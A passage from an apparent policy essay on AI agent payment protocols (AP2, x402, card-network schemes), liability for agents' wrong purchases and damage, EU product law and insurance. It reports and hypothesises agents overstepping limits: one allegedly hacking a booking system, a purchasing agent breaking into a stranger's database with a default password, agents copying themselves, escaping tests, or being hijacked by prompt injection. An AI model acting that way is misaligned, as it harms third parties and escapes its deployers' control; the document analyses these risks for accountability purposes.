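1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The manager reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both with the manager's cryptographic key. The mandates name the agent's own key, so another program can't use them.
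2. The agent fills a cart at a supplier's shop. The supplier signs the checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the document.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the firm's bank or wallet provider, which checks the order against the manager's spending limits and issues a token for this purchase.
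5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier's software compares the order with the cart and with the manager's limits, then charges the token.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The processor and the supplier each sign a receipt.

If the manager stays at the desk, open mandates are unnecessary because the manager signs the final order directly. A supplier that doubts an agent's order can also insist that the manager sign it.

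So the supplier sees the goods and the limits on what the agent may buy, while the bank sees the amount, the spending limits and the fingerprint of the checkout. The bank doesn't need a list of the seals. This protects the firm's privacy, but it also means the bank can't tell by itself whether the agent bought the right seals.

As with OAuth permissions, the limits work only if software can check them. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. "Delivery by Friday" would need a new type of limit, which AP2 lets people define. "Seals that fit our pump" is harder to turn into a limit that software can check. The manager could give an exact part number, but finding the right seal was one of the agent's tasks.

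AP2's *Flow Examples* allows the company that provides the agent to sign in the user's place. The signature then shows only that this company vouches for the user's approval, and the company may itself be at fault in a dispute.

Repeated purchases are another weak point. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the seller or bank has rejected the previous attempt. But if an agent breaks this rule and orders from two suppliers, each order can look valid on its own, as can happen when an agent copies itself. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards, released for comment a draft proposal for a shared service to track cumulative budgets and recurring purchases.

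Even good rules work only if companies implement them well. The AAIF reports that researchers found 33 vulnerabilities across three agent shopping platforms in July 2026. Weak checks in the payment process made attacks possible regardless of which model the agent used.

### How the other schemes differ

AP2 deals with proof of what the user approved, while OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol deals mainly with the purchase itself. It lets an agent in ChatGPT place an order with a shop, which remains the seller. Google's closest equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* makes AP2 an optional extension that applies only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

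Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is for ordinary shop websites. It builds on Web Bot Auth signatures by letting the agent declare whether it is browsing or trying to pay. Mastercard gives agents tokens in place of card numbers and lets only registered agents use them (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Mastercard and Google also wrote Verifiable Intent, a format for records of the user's approval that shops and issuers can check independently. Birch, who writes about digital identity, objects that registration with a card network doesn't give a shop portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent represents.

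x402, created by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, does without cards. An agent asks a website for a service, and the website replies with web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent pays in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and sends proof of payment. This suits digital services that cost a fraction of a cent, for which a card's fixed fees would exceed the price. There is also no card issuer to reverse the payment if the service turns out to be worthless.

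The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives platform neutrality as a reason for the transfer. Having a neutral body run AP2 may reassure Google's competitors, but the protocol has only reached version 0.2. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

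### Completed purchases, tests and forecasts

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, but it withdrew the feature in March 2026. Only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools at the time, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The research firm Forrester found that use by American consumers stayed low. Walmart said shoppers were about a third as likely to buy a product inside the chat as they were after clicking through to its site. OpenAI turned to helping people find and compare products, and most shops with ChatGPT apps now appear to send customers to their own checkouts.

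Meta's Muse, a personal agent launched in September 2026, has done much better. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, and Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week because volumes exceeded expectations. Muse relies on existing payment methods, and the user approves each total. According to Stripe, Muse pays through Link at the million or more businesses that accept it and with a single-use virtual card elsewhere.

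The scale is still hard to judge because Meta's figures include the number of users and the average purchase, but not the number of purchases. If a tenth of those users each bought one $200 item, they would have spent about $200 million in total. By comparison, US online spending over the 2025 holiday season was $257.8 billion.

*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent.

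| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Visa: "hundreds" of transactions | Completed purchases in pilots |
| February 2026 | Alipay: 120 million transactions | Completed purchases, mostly food and drink ordered through Alibaba's Qwen app |
| March 2026 | Santander and Mastercard: one payment | A test in a controlled environment |
| July 2026 | Visa: more than 30 European issuers and merchants | Participants in live transactions |
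| By October 2026 | Mastercard: all its European issuers | Banks able to support its agent payments |
| October 2026 | Meta: 10 million users | People who set up Muse, whether or not they bought anything |
| Black Friday 2026 | One order in 6,150 | Share of orders placed by agents |
| By 2030 | $3 trillion to $5 trillion | A forecast of agent-led commerce by McKinsey and other analysts |

Alipay's count of completed purchases is by far the largest, but it comes from an unusually favourable setting. Companies linked to Alibaba provide the app, the payment system and the marketplace, so no unfamiliar shop or bank has to accept the agent. The count also doesn't show how much the agent decided for itself, or how many people would have ordered without a promotion.

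The card networks' figures mostly measure readiness, and a bank that can process agent payments may have processed very few. But counts of agents' orders may be too low, because an agent's purchase with a virtual card on an ordinary website can look like any other. EMVCo says it may develop a common marker for agent transactions. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a related problem for retailers. A shopper may use an agent to compare products and then buy somewhere else, so the agent can influence a sale that isn't attributed to it.

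### Who pays for a wrong purchase

In American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce*, a JPMorgan payments executive described a customer who asks an agent for the cheapest silver iPhone, and the agent buys a blue one. The executive did not yet know who should be liable, but said that ideally it would be whoever made the mistake.

The usual remedy for a bad card purchase is a chargeback. The customer complains to the issuer, which can take the money back from the shop's bank, and the shop can contest the claim. This works well when goods never arrive or don't match their description. But here the shop has sent the phone the agent ordered, so the customer would have to argue that the payment itself was unauthorised.

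Card networks divide fraud losses between issuers and shops according to whether the shop used 3-D Secure, a system in which the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity. If it did, the issuer generally bears the loss; otherwise, the shop does. Neither the issuer nor the shop made the mistake with the blue phone. The agent's provider may have made it, but these rules don't assign losses to providers.

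In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could end up paying for agents' errors, because the regulation makes them liable for unauthorised and incorrect transfers. Much depends on whether the agent had authority to make the payment. Under the regulation's official commentary, if you lend your card to somebody who spends more than you agreed, you bear the loss until you tell the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. If courts treat agents the same way, customers will bear the loss when an agent they authorised buys the wrong thing. Credit card law caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't cover spending by someone with authority to use the card.

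A payment made with a stolen agent token would be much easier to classify as unauthorised than one caused by a prompt injection, where the customer gave the agent authority but an outsider caused the purchase.

Refunds under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive also depend on consent. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who approved the payment has to seek a refund from the seller. European consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, so the blue phone could be sent back. That right doesn't cover businesses or made-to-measure goods, so the pump firm couldn't use it to return its seals.

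European rules also make it harder for agents to buy things while the user is absent. Customers normally have to authenticate an online payment by approving a specific amount and payee. A manager can do that when signing a final order, but may not yet know the supplier or price when signing an open mandate. Exemptions exist, for example for some small payments, so the rules don't block all unattended purchases.

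JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* makes anyone who uses an agent responsible for its errors, including "if it performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". The terms also require agents to identify themselves, and they allow the bank to block agents.

This clause may protect the bank less than it appears to. The terms also state that they don't reduce the bank's legal obligations to clients, and US law prevents consumers from signing away their Regulation E rights. The terms are written for agents that use the bank's own systems, so it is less clear how they apply when an agent uses a Chase card at a shop. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that JPMorgan's head of merchant services, Mike Lozanoff, said in an interview that it wasn't clear who would have to fix an agent's mistaken purchase. The clause is probably an attempt to settle part of that question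 by contract.

Regulation E doesn't cover the pump firm's business account, so the firm depends more on its contracts and on card network rules. AP2 leaves disputes to others, but its records would probably affect the outcome.

| What went wrong | What the AP2 records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier sent different seals from those ordered | The goods don't match the signed checkout | Supplier |
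| The agent ordered the wrong size within its limits | The order met every limit the manager signed | Pump firm |
| The agent spent $5,000 despite a $2,000 limit | The bank or processor accepted an order it should have rejected | Bank or processor |
| The agent's provider signed without the manager's approval | A valid signature from the provider, but no proof from the manager | Disputed between the firm, the provider and the bank |

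In the second case, AP2 gives the supplier strong evidence against the pump firm. In the earlier rule for deployers, this lowers *e*, the share of losses that the firm can leave to others. The firm has more reason to check the part number before the agent orders, but AP2 also becomes less attractive to it.

### What payment records add to oversight

Payment records are useful to outsiders because the deployer doesn't control all the copies. The bank, the network and the processor keep their own, so the pump firm can't hide a purchase by deleting it from its files. An ordinary card record gives the date, the amount and the payee. AP2 adds what the user authorised and what the seller offered, in documents that nobody can alter without being detected.

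Putting those documents together still takes cooperation. The bank holds the payment mandate, but it has to get the checkout mandate from the supplier or the agent, and one of them may be unwilling to provide it. AP2 doesn't yet specify how long parties must keep the records or how investigators can retrieve them. Payment records also don't show why the agent chose a supplier or whether text on a website misled it.

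A bank could also use payments to spot trouble early, such as an agent that suddenly starts paying dozens of new suppliers. But to apply special rules to agents, the bank needs to know which payments come from them. A common marker for agents' payments would help with this as well as with counting sales.

### Restricting agents' access to money

Hadfield and colleagues want to stop rogue agents and agents used by criminals from building up wealth. They propose compliance checks before an agent can pay, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

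The main objection, which Hadfield and colleagues also raise themselves, is that strict limits could push the most dangerous agents to places where authorities see the least. An agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrency, where it can open a wallet without proving its identity and payments are hard to reverse. It might earn money in the informal economy and store it in wallets that nobody connects with it. To address this, they suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly authorises it. They consider this a better start than identity checks across the whole economy, which would be burdensome and hard to apply consistently.

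Training would help with agents that go wrong despite their developer's efforts, but it would do little against a criminal who modifies a model with public weights. Training would also have to allow legitimate x402 payments. For example, a company could let its agent spend $5 a day in stablecoins but not open new wallets.

The objection is strongest against broad restrictions. If a bank refused all agents, honest users would also have a reason to move to cryptocurrency, and criminals would be harder to pick out among them. A narrower rule could forbid banks to open an account for an agent unless a person or company takes responsibility for the agent. This would hardly affect the pump firm, because its agent spends from the firm's own account. A rogue agent could still use cryptocurrency, but it would have to find sellers who accept it or someone willing to exchange it for ordinary money.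 Cryptocurrency exchanges would therefore be a useful place for further checks. Some stablecoin issuers can also freeze their coins, which makes those coins somewhat easier to control than Hadfield and colleagues' general description of cryptocurrency implies.

### Whether payments are a gate

Payment technology isn't holding back agents that shop for consumers. Muse buys from ordinary shops with cards that people already have, without needing every shop to adopt AP2. Approving each total takes a few seconds, which is little time for a $200 purchase. The need for approval supports part of Shikiar's argument in the World Economic Forum article that verified consent is important, but a button in an app can provide enough of it for purchases of this size.

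Instant Checkout shows that a working way to pay isn't enough either. It had a payment system and access to ChatGPT's large audience, but few merchants joined and the products sold poorly. Merchants have commercial reasons to hesitate, which would remain even if every bank adopted the same protocol. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption because businesses don't want to give up their relationships with customers. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete.

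Demand is uncertain too. In a Vogue Business survey reported by Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, 31 per cent of respondents said they would hand shopping over to an agent, and 72 per cent said they wouldn't share their card details with AI. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42 per cent said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. The questions differ, and survey answers are a weak guide to how people will use a free agent on their phone. But the Black Friday figures also suggest that many people want help choosing but prefer to place the order themselves.

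The case that payment infrastructure limits agents is stronger for very small and very large payments. Cards are uneconomic for a payment of a tenth of a cent, so x402 makes possible some transactions between programs that otherwise wouldn't happen individually, though a prepaid account or a subscription can often be used instead. For a large order, a supplier that wants proof of who approved it may also want to know who pays if the order is wrong. Better mandates would supply the proof, but settling who pays requires a rule or a contract.

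Dispute rules are most likely to matter when an agent buys without approval for each purchase, because nobody checks the order before the payment goes through. Link already lets users choose between approving each purchase and approving a budget that the agent can spend on its own. If users still approve each purchase even for cheap, returnable goods, they probably doubt the agent more than the dispute rules. If they use budgets for those goods but not for expensive or custom-made ones, uncertainty over who bears the loss becomes a more likely reason for their caution.

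## Liability rules and insurance

People who dispute a mistaken payment usually have a contract with someone involved in it, such as a bank or a shop. But an agent can harm someone who has never dealt with its user. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person.

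### Who pays for a stranger's damaged computer system

Suppose the pump firm's agent does something similar. It tries a default password on a small distributor's database to find out whether the distributor has the right seals in stock, gets in, and accidentally corrupts the order records. The distributor spends $40,000 on repairs. It has no connection with the pump firm or the agent's provider.

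Contract law doesn't help the distributor, because it has no contract with either company. If the pump firm has to pay, its contract with the provider affects whether it can recover the money. The security newsletter secureagentics, in *Update 46 who is actually accountable*, reports that the major model providers disclaim liability in their terms, so the firm that deployed the agent bears the loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones, but a pump repair firm probably can't.

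To win a negligence claim, the distributor has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Against the pump firm, it might argue that the manager gave the agent too much freedom or that nobody watched what it did. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how carefully a company chose its AI vendor. Against the provider, the distributor would have to find fault with how the provider tested, released, monitored or restricted the agent, which is difficult while people still disagree about what precautions are reasonable.

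Either company could also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that AI agents produce outcomes that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate. This defense is less convincing for hacking now that several AI companies have disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it isn't always clear whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

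Agency law could be simpler for the distributor. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. But an employer is normally liable only if a person did wrong, and the law doesn't regard software as a person. The pump firm could also argue that breaking into databases was no part of the agent's job.

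Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for certain kinds of damage even if it took reasonable care. The distributor would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused its loss. In the United States, it might first have to persuade a court that the agent is a product. The Next Web reports that courts there have barely begun to decide whether a model is a product, a service or something new.

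| Branch of law | What the distributor must show against the pump firm | What it must show against the provider | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A contract, which it doesn't have | A contract, which it doesn't have | At the outset |
| Negligence | Careless choice, set-up or supervision of the agent | Careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards | No settled standard of care; the harm may have been hard to foresee |
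| Agency | The agent was working for the firm when it did wrong | The agent was working for the provider, which is unlikely | Software is not a legal person; hacking may fall outside the job |
| Product liability | The firm made or sold the agent, which it didn't | A defect that caused the damage | Software may not count as a product in the US; EU law excludes business losses |

None of this matters until the distributor finds out who sent the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a household that lets its AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Agents from several companies had worked on the problem, some of them no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

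Courts can sometimes infer fault without an explanation of an AI's inner workings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. A court could likewise infer that something went wrong when a purchasing agent logged in to a stranger's database. But that inference wouldn't establish whether the firm's instructions or the provider's model was to blame, and the companies that customised and hosted the agent may also share responsibility.

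### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms that software is a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Member states must bring national laws into force by 9 December 2026. Those laws will apply to products that reach the market or enter service from that date, so an agent already on sale by then will stay under the old rules, at least until an update substantially changes it.

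A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, so an online shop could be strictly liable for its own-brand shopping assistant. The pump firm, which only uses an agent, probably isn't a manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, takes the same view of businesses that only use AI internally. But the definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a firm that builds its own agent has less reason to assume it isn't a manufacturer.

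A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several provisions suit agents well:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.
- Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe.
- If an outsider exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. A provider whose agent is too easy to hijack couldn't simply blame whoever wrote the prompt injection.
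- Contract terms cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a provider's standard disclaimer gives it no protection here.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can still rebut any of these presumptions.

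Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They usually can't avoid it by showing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software they still control or from a missing security update.

The distributor cannot claim under these rules, though they would help it greatly, because the directive compensates only natural persons (people, not companies), and only for some of their losses.

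| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Corrupts a company's order records | No, because the victim is a company |
| Corrupts a sole trader's work files | No, because the trader uses the data for work |
| Ruins a laptop that a sole trader also uses at home | Yes, for the laptop |
| Deletes somebody's family photos | Yes, unless the person can restore them at no cost |
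| Spends somebody's money on the wrong thing | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Reveals somebody's medical records | No, though data protection law may allow a claim |

*Agents IA* (2026), from the trade publication ActuIA, makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents. They will have to pay for injuries and for personal data that a defect destroys, but not for lost money. The new law therefore mostly excludes the losses that purchasing agents are most likely to cause, such as bad orders and disrupted businesses. The distributor would have to rely on national negligence law, without the directive's help on evidence.

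### Which countries are ready

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since passed its law, on 8 October, and published it on 27 October. Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but its government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

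If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, victims there generally can't sue a company directly under the directive. National courts would have to interpret their old laws in line with it as far as possible, which leaves room for argument about software.

The national laws will also differ. According to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), nine countries' laws or drafts keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Finland's draft does not. If an agent broke into computers in a way no tester had imagined and destroyed somebody's personal files, the provider might have this defence in Germany but not in Finland. Finland and Sweden also use looser wording for the difficulties that trigger the presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive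 allows this.

The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission to clarify when courts should presume a defect, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. The law is unclear on some of this, but companies may also want guidance because it could narrow the presumptions.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

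In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence claims. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault led to the AI's harmful output. The directive would not have made anyone strictly liable, but businesses could have used it as well as individuals. Victims like the distributor therefore lost the most when the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

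The Commission withdrew it as part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the parties that support the Commission's president split in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that parts of the Act are not yet in force.

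Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, has also said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The Act may be enough to prevent harm, since the Commission can now demand information from leading AI companies and fine them, but a fine doesn't pay for the distributor's repairs. Van Sparrentak's point about testing also points to a possible gap in the product rules. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and a company whose experimental agent escapes a test and damages an outsider's system might use this defence.

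Kokalari's stronger argument against passing another law immediately is that nobody yet knows how courts will apply the product rules to AI, and that a second set of rules could overlap with them. This argument is weaker for companies and other victims whom the product rules exclude, because experience with those rules will not help them.

### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But lawsuits can guarantee safety only if the law makes somebody liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly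 liable. Victims would then have to prove negligence.

The main federal hacking law fits agents poorly because it requires intent, and the pump firm's manager intended only to buy seals. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, worries that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anybody being liable. Victims can still win a negligence case, where they don't have to prove intent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that important gaps remain, especially for companies that develop models.

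Two proposals in Congress would help victims in different ways. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it hadn't reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm however careful they had been. The distributor would gain more from Trahan's bill, because the senators' bill would require it to show that the developer's limits were unreasonable. That could be difficult when the agent only tried a default password. Both bills focus on developers, so the pump firm's own liability would still depend mainly on existing law.

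California's AB 316 prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan (2026) sees a gap in liability rules when agents from several developers work together and no person directly authorised the combination. Legislators could make all the developers liable for the full loss, divide it according to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Srinivasan also argues that even perfect logs won't help unless identity standards connect each agent to someone responsible for it.

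The best-known rulings on companies' AI systems come from outside the United States. Air Canada lost a 2024 Canadian case in which it argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and that the airline wasn't responsible for a discount the chatbot had promised. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers themselves. Both cases suggest that courts won't let a company avoid responsibility for what its AI says. But they concern false statements by a company's own system, and the companies were easy to identify. They don't settle who pays when a customer's agent damages a stranger's computer.

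In the United States, OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits over alleged harm from ChatGPT by August 2026, according to Axios. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, and cases under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws could follow. The lawsuits may clarify what care AI companies owe their users, but an enforcement case over the breach would be more relevant to the care they owe people who are not their users.

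### Making agents legal persons

Another approach is to give AI agents a form of legal personhood, so that victims can sue an entity that has its own money. American corporate law doesn't currently allow a company run entirely by AI. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

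Under their proposal, the pump firm would set up an A-corp and give its digital certificate to an AI manager. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $2,000 on seals. Every legally valid action would carry the A-corp's certificate, so a supplier could trace an order to the A-corp and then to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a responsible human "thin" identity.

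They also want "thick" identity, which means telling one AI actor from another even when agents copy themselves and share work. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that agents need to pursue their goals, so the AIs running it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. In time, they argue, each A-corp would become a stable unit that the law could deter by taking away its assets. This argument assumes that agents have fairly consistent goals and respond to losses. That may be true of some future agents, but it is doubtful for one that exists only long enough to buy a set of seals.

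The main objection is that an A-corp could shield its owners. Suppose the pump firm puts $5,000 into an A-corp that does all its buying, and the A-corp causes the distributor $40,000 of damage. The distributor recovers $5,000 and has to pursue the owners for the rest. The firm could argue that the A-corp is responsible for its own actions, as Air Canada unsuccessfully argued about its chatbot. Arbel and colleagues would make owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. But this is close to negligence, so the distributor would again face the problem that legal personhood was supposed to solve.

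Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring A-corps to hold more capital or buy insurance. They could also make owners fully liable, though it would then be less clear why the agent needs to be a separate legal person. The proposal's certificates and registry may be its most useful parts, because they could help victims find a responsible human even if agents never become legal persons. Certificates would help the distributor less, because its database checked only a password.

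### What insurers cover

Insurance can protect a small firm from a claim it can't afford and give the victim a better chance of receiving what a court awards. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it as they would any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. These are the policies that businesses buy against claims for injury and property damage. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

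| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. This probably covers most agents, since they act by writing text or code. The words "arising out of" could lead to more disputes. Suppose a firm's agent orders the wrong seal for a pump, an employee fits it, and the pump leaks and injures a customer. The insurer might say that the injury arose from AI, while the firm blames the employee for not checking the part.

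It is unclear how common the exclusions are. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but gave no count. Those requests also don't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. The exclusions may make little difference for the distributor's order records, because standard general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data.

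Claims over electronic data are more likely to fall under cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually cover losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access. If the pump firm's agent deletes the firm's own files using access the manager gave it, there may be no such event. Some insurers may decide that an expensive mistake by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber loss.

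The distributor, by contrast, has suffered an ordinary break-in, so its own cyber policy may well pay to get its business running again. But the pump firm pays nothing unless the distributor's insurer can identify it and win a claim against it.

Armilla AI, Munich Re (through aiSure) and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, such as underperforming models, false output and intellectual property infringement. Beazley says it is developing new cover as AI risks emerge, and QBE has been improving protection for some of them. But a policy that pays when a model underperforms may not pay when an agent breaks into someone else's database.

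Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. They also worry that one faulty model could cause losses at many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of a $40,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about two claims a year, costing $80,000, and will rarely see more than seven. If all the firms use the same agent and a single fault affects them together, the average cost is still $80,000 a year, but in one year out of 500, on average, the insurer owes $40 million. The insurer needs far more capital to cover the second case.

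Insurers could become useful outside overseers of AI agents, because they have a financial reason to ask for spending limits, reliable logs and a way to stop an agent. Little is public about which of these they require. Sasha Romanosky of RAND, a research organisation, said in August that people were still working out which security controls agents need. Until that is settled, insurers have little evidence for how large a discount each control deserves.

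### Does unclear liability deter careful firms?

Some people argue that unclear liability discourages careful firms from using agents. Others argue that weak liability encourages deployment, because firms can leave others with the losses. The relevant term in the deployment rule is *e*, the share of losses that outsiders can't recover.

Suppose the pump firm's agent saves $4 on each order and costs $1 to check. Once in 10,000 orders, it does $40,000 of damage to a stranger, an average of $4 an order. Suppose also that the stranger has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the firm and then a 50 per cent chance of winning the case, and that the firm can pay in 80 per cent of cases. Multiplying these gives a 20 per cent chance of compensation, so *e* is 0.8.

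| Legal position | Average cost to the firm per order | Does the firm use the agent to save $4? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm always pays in full | $5.00 | No |
| The stranger has a 20 per cent chance of compensation | $1.80 | Yes |
| The firm thinks each of these is equally likely | $3.40 | Yes |

In every row the agent costs society $5 an order, so society loses a net $1 each time the firm uses it. A firm that looks only at averages is less deterred by unclear liability than by clear liability for the full loss. But a firm that a $40,000 judgment would bankrupt can't safely rely on averages, so unclear liability is most likely to deter small firms that can't get insurance but have too much to lose to ignore a lawsuit.

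Most of the evidence that unclear liability deters firms comes from what people say. The financial firms and regulators who discussed AI with FinRegLab wanted clearer rules, and EU lawmakers justified the new product rules partly by saying that legal certainty would encourage businesses to adopt AI. In McKinsey's survey, only large firms increased their use of agents. This is consistent with small firms fearing lawsuits more, but their smaller budgets could also explain it. Firms in general don't need certainty about liability before they use agents, since they are deploying them before the courts have settled who pays.

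There is better evidence that the law leaves some third parties with weak claims than that firms use more agents as a result. Providers' standard terms push losses onto deployers, European product law excludes claims by businesses, and American victims usually have to prove negligence. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed by August caused no reported damage, according to Claims Journal, so they are a poor test of whether victims get paid. Fraudsters and firms with few assets have the most to gain from weak liability, while established companies with money and reputations to lose have much less to gain.

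The evidence therefore favours the concern about weak liability when the victim is a stranger, particularly a business. The concern about deterrence is more plausible for small uninsured firms, and for banks and hospitals, which answer to regulators as well as victims. Schneier thinks that proper liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable. Under the deployment rule, that would be good if those uses cost society more than they save, but bad if firms abandon useful agents because no insurer will cover a rare loss.

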